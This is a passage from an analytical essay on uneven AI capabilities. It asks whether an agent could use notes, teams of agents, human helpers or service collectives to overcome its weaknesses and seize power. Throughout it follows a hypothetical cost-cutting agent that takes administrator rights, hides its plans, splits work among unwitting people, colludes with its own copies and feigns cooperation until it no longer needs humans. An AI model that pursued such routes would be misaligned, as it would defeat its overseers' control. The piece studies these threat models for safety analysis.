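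Most of these doubts concern growth over several orders of magnitude, and an uneven agent may need far less. Becoming as persistent as many people already are would, by itself, triple its chance of success on the longest route. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. The point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because testing whether a change has stopped the agent from abandoning six-week projects may take six weeks, and faster programming won't make managers answer emails sooner.

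Self-improvement is also hard to do in secret. The agent would need a lot of computing power and access to its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Its developer would probably notice if it took either.

### Tools and notes

Letting an agent keep notes is much easier than improving its memory. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing), Mollick identifies memory as a major source of unevenness, because language models do not permanently learn new tasks as they work. Notes can make up for part of this weakness, and GPT-6 Astra did even better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software preserved its earlier reasoning as well as its notes.

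Notes are less help to an agent with poor judgment, because it has to judge what is worth writing down. The cost-cutting agent won't record that the finance director looked annoyed if it doesn't realise this matters.

Notes and outside tools also leave evidence. An agent that plans to take administrator rights over several weeks must either write the plan where the company might read it or risk forgetting it. The company can also alter the notes or withdraw a tool, so an agent that relies on outside software for persistence depends on whoever controls that software.

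### Teams of agents

In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof was found by a group of about 10,000 agents running at once on an unreleased model. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

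The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output while working on the problem (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents seem to have done most of their work alone. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

A team like this can make up for weak persistence, because no agent has to stay on track throughout if others can build on what it found. But people made many of the strategic decisions, so the Navier–Stokes result is poor evidence that a team of agents can supply the judgment its members lack. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different versions to different groups. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Later, they used a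 coding tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

Copies of one model can't repair a weakness they all share. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, illustrate this with a simple model of a firm that needs both coding and writing. They average each skill over the firm's members and combine the averages $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$ so that the weaker one counts for more:

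$$L=\frac{2}{1/\bar y_1+1/\bar y_2}$$

In their example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Here is how teams of ten would compare, including a team of copies of an AI that scores 4 at both:

| Team | Average coding | Average writing | Competence, *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten coders | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Nine coders and one writer | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Ten copies of the AI | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
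| Five coders and five writers | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The AI is far more competent than any single specialist, but a balanced team of specialists outperforms any number of copies of the AI. Replacing even one of ten coders with a writer makes a large difference to how well the team does.

The cost-cutting agent's copies would probably share its goals, but they would be just as bad with people. A different model might be good with people, but it might also have other goals and report the plan.

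Agents must also work together well, but Imas and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which they did not. Teams of language-model agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing off work or failed to check results. On planning tasks with many dependent steps, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 percent.

Better coordination could change this quickly. In the same example, a firm whose members have an average coordination score of *c* is most productive per member at a size of

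$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c}-1$$

That is 6 members when *c* is 0.75, about 16 when it is 0.9 and 174 when it is 0.99. When *c* is above 1, a larger firm always does better. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) argues that an operator could trigger system-wide coordination in a group of AI agents just by improving how they communicate. Tests of individual agents would not detect the change, because no agent's capability profile would have changed.

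Large teams of agents are expensive and easy to notice. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort in the millions of dollars. An agent acting without permission would have to obtain that much computing power and hide millions of messages. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated its agents throughout.

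### Help from people

People can sign contracts and do physical work, and they know things about their workplaces that nobody has written down. An agent may need only a little of this help. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable prompts and software, reproduced and updated 12 medical reviews in two days, work that normally takes about 12 work-years. It couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1 percent of the errors, but a human expert still had to deal with them.

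An agent that needs so little help could split the work among people who never see the whole plan. The cost-cutting agent might ask one contractor to phone a supplier and another to find out who approves the budget. But each request could make someone suspicious, and helpers can refuse or leave. Choosing and managing them also takes the people skills that the agent wanted help with.

Toner thinks "centaurs", teams of humans and AI, may remain important for a long time because people can compensate for the AI's weaknesses. People who use AI for harmful ends could do the same.

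### Whether a system of services has goals of its own

Specialised systems could also cover for one another's weaknesses without any of them trying to. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a component. Some services develop new ones. Together they could do whatever a general superintelligence could, although none has a goal beyond its task. A translation system gains nothing by surviving after it has translated its text, so it has no instrumental reason to seek power, however intelligent it is.

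Drexler denies that the collection of services as a whole would be an agent. Services can compete with and criticize one another, and there is no standard way to combine the utilities of many agents into one. Some of Bostrom's instrumental goals would reappear, but only as "tropisms", or tendencies of the whole system. For example, people keep useful services running and pay for more of them, so the system survives and gains resources without planning to. Drexler compares it to the global economy, which also survives and gains resources without having a will.

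This seems right for systems in which every part has a short, bounded task. But a single part with a longer-term goal could use the others to pursue that goal. For example, if the cost-cutting agent could call on a negotiation service, it could cut costs using a skill it lacks. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a unified agent, and considers it a real concern that harmful agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it.

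*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a more recent version of this idea, "patchwork AGI", in which general ability emerges from many agents with complementary skills. It predicts that shared communication standards will matter as much as the agents' individual skills. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents can do more as a group than they could separately, and that this requires shared objectives as well as complementary contributions. A group that works well together may therefore be closer to having a common goal than Drexler's competing services would be, at least until the task ends.

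Drexler thinks it is easy to prevent services from colluding if they are diverse and any of them can expose a deception. Suppose ten critics each have a 50% chance of going along with a deception. All ten go along about once in 1,000 cases if they decide independently, but half the time if they are copies that always decide alike. The agents in the Navier–Stokes group shared an objective, exchanged messages, and ran the same model or successive versions of it. Drexler lists similarity and shared objectives among the conditions that favour collusion, though he thinks large numbers make collusion harder.

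### Needing people as a reason to cooperate

An agent that needs people to achieve its goal has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Suppose an agent and a group of people together produce 100 units of something, and the agent gets 60. If the agent seized control, it could keep everything, but it would have to do the people's work itself. If output then fell to 30, it would be worse off. Cooperation remains better until the agent can produce more than 60 units alone, or about 67 if trying to take over has a 10 percent chance of leaving it with nothing.

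Nobody could tell from the agent's behaviour that it was approaching that point. With the 10 percent risk, it cooperates if it could produce 40 or 65 units alone, but stops cooperating at 70. Years of good behaviour would be evidence that it had needed people, but much weaker evidence about how it would treat them once it no longer needed them. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI pretends to be nice for a period while it prepares.

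The agent can stop needing people without improving if other AI systems learn to do their work. The model in *Organizing Intelligence* suggests that this could take a while. Its human coordinators are bad at both coding and writing, but each earns 2.41 in a firm, compared with 0.70 alone, because they help everyone else work together. People could stay valuable as coordinators as long as AI agents coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues find that human employment changes gradually when AI replaces workers inside mixed firms, but can change suddenly when firms of AI agents outcompete human ones.

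An agent that needs people's work doesn't necessarily need their goodwill, since it might get the work by threats or deception. And needing ten engineers doesn't give it a similar reason to care about everyone else.

An agent's dependence on people restrains it only if the agent recognises that dependence. The cost-cutting agent might lock out the staff who maintain its servers before it learns what they do. An agent that does recognise its dependence has a reason to end it, because the people it relies on can withdraw their help.

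### Whether unevenness will last

These workarounds matter less if the weaknesses are about to disappear. Toner, who works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives four reasons why they might persist:

- **Some work is hard to verify.** Reinforcement learning works best with a clear signal of success, which mathematics and coding provide. Business strategy doesn't, and neither does planning a child's summer.
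- **Some context is hard to supply.** A colleague of Toner's who manages the centre's finances has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception.
- **Some settings have adversaries.** Nobody is trying to make a scientist's AI assistant fail, but a military system has enemies who are.
- **Some work is physical.** Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments and tinkers with them until they work.

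An agent trying to take power from people who resist would probably face at least the first three obstacles. Hacking also involves an adversary, but it is easy to check whether a break-in has worked, which may be part of why AI systems are already so good at it.

Mollick argues in One Useful Thing that even slight unevenness can create bottlenecks, because a system works only as well as its worst component. Some bottlenecks have nothing to do with ability. If AI found drug candidates ten times as fast, clinical trials would still need human patients and time to monitor them. But Mollick expects AI companies to target any single problem that holds back a whole system, which he calls a "reverse salient", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes. Solving one can suddenly improve what AI systems can do. For instance, they could already summarize a book well but made dull slides until a better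 image generator removed that limit.

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) reach a compatible conclusion from theory. They treat training as a limited resource that goes mostly to the skills the objective rewards. More training on the same narrow objective won't necessarily make a model's skills more even, but adding an objective for a neglected skill can help.

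The opposing view is that AI will soon automate AI research and then fix its remaining weaknesses. Toner acknowledges that this might be right, and some results from 2026 support it. The leading systems mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games within months, and AI's contributions to research have probably sped up progress at Anthropic. In Morris and colleagues' two-task example, the later Gemini model is also less jagged than the earlier one.

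Progress has been less impressive where success is hard to check, as in Epoch's office tasks and the evaluations that METR asked models to design. Automated researchers would face this problem too, since they can't train a model to have better judgment without some way to tell good judgment from bad. But scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people have to judge the work by hand, rose steeply in about a year. The difficulty of verifying work may therefore be a smaller obstacle than Toner suggests.

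AI will probably stay uneven for some time, but any particular weakness may not last. Mollick discusses a picture by Tomas Pueyo in which AI remains uneven while even its worst skills overtake people's. Toner also thinks AI could stay uneven and still eventually surpass humans at most or all things, and that we should pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive.

For the cost-cutting agent, the order in which developers fixed its weaknesses could matter a great deal. If they fixed its persistence first, it would carry out long plans without foreseeing how people would react, which could cause more accidents and failed attempts to gain power. If they fixed its model of people first, it might see good reasons to hold back, or it might learn to avoid suspicion. Commercial pressure favours fixing the weakness that costs customers more, which may not be the safer one to fix first.
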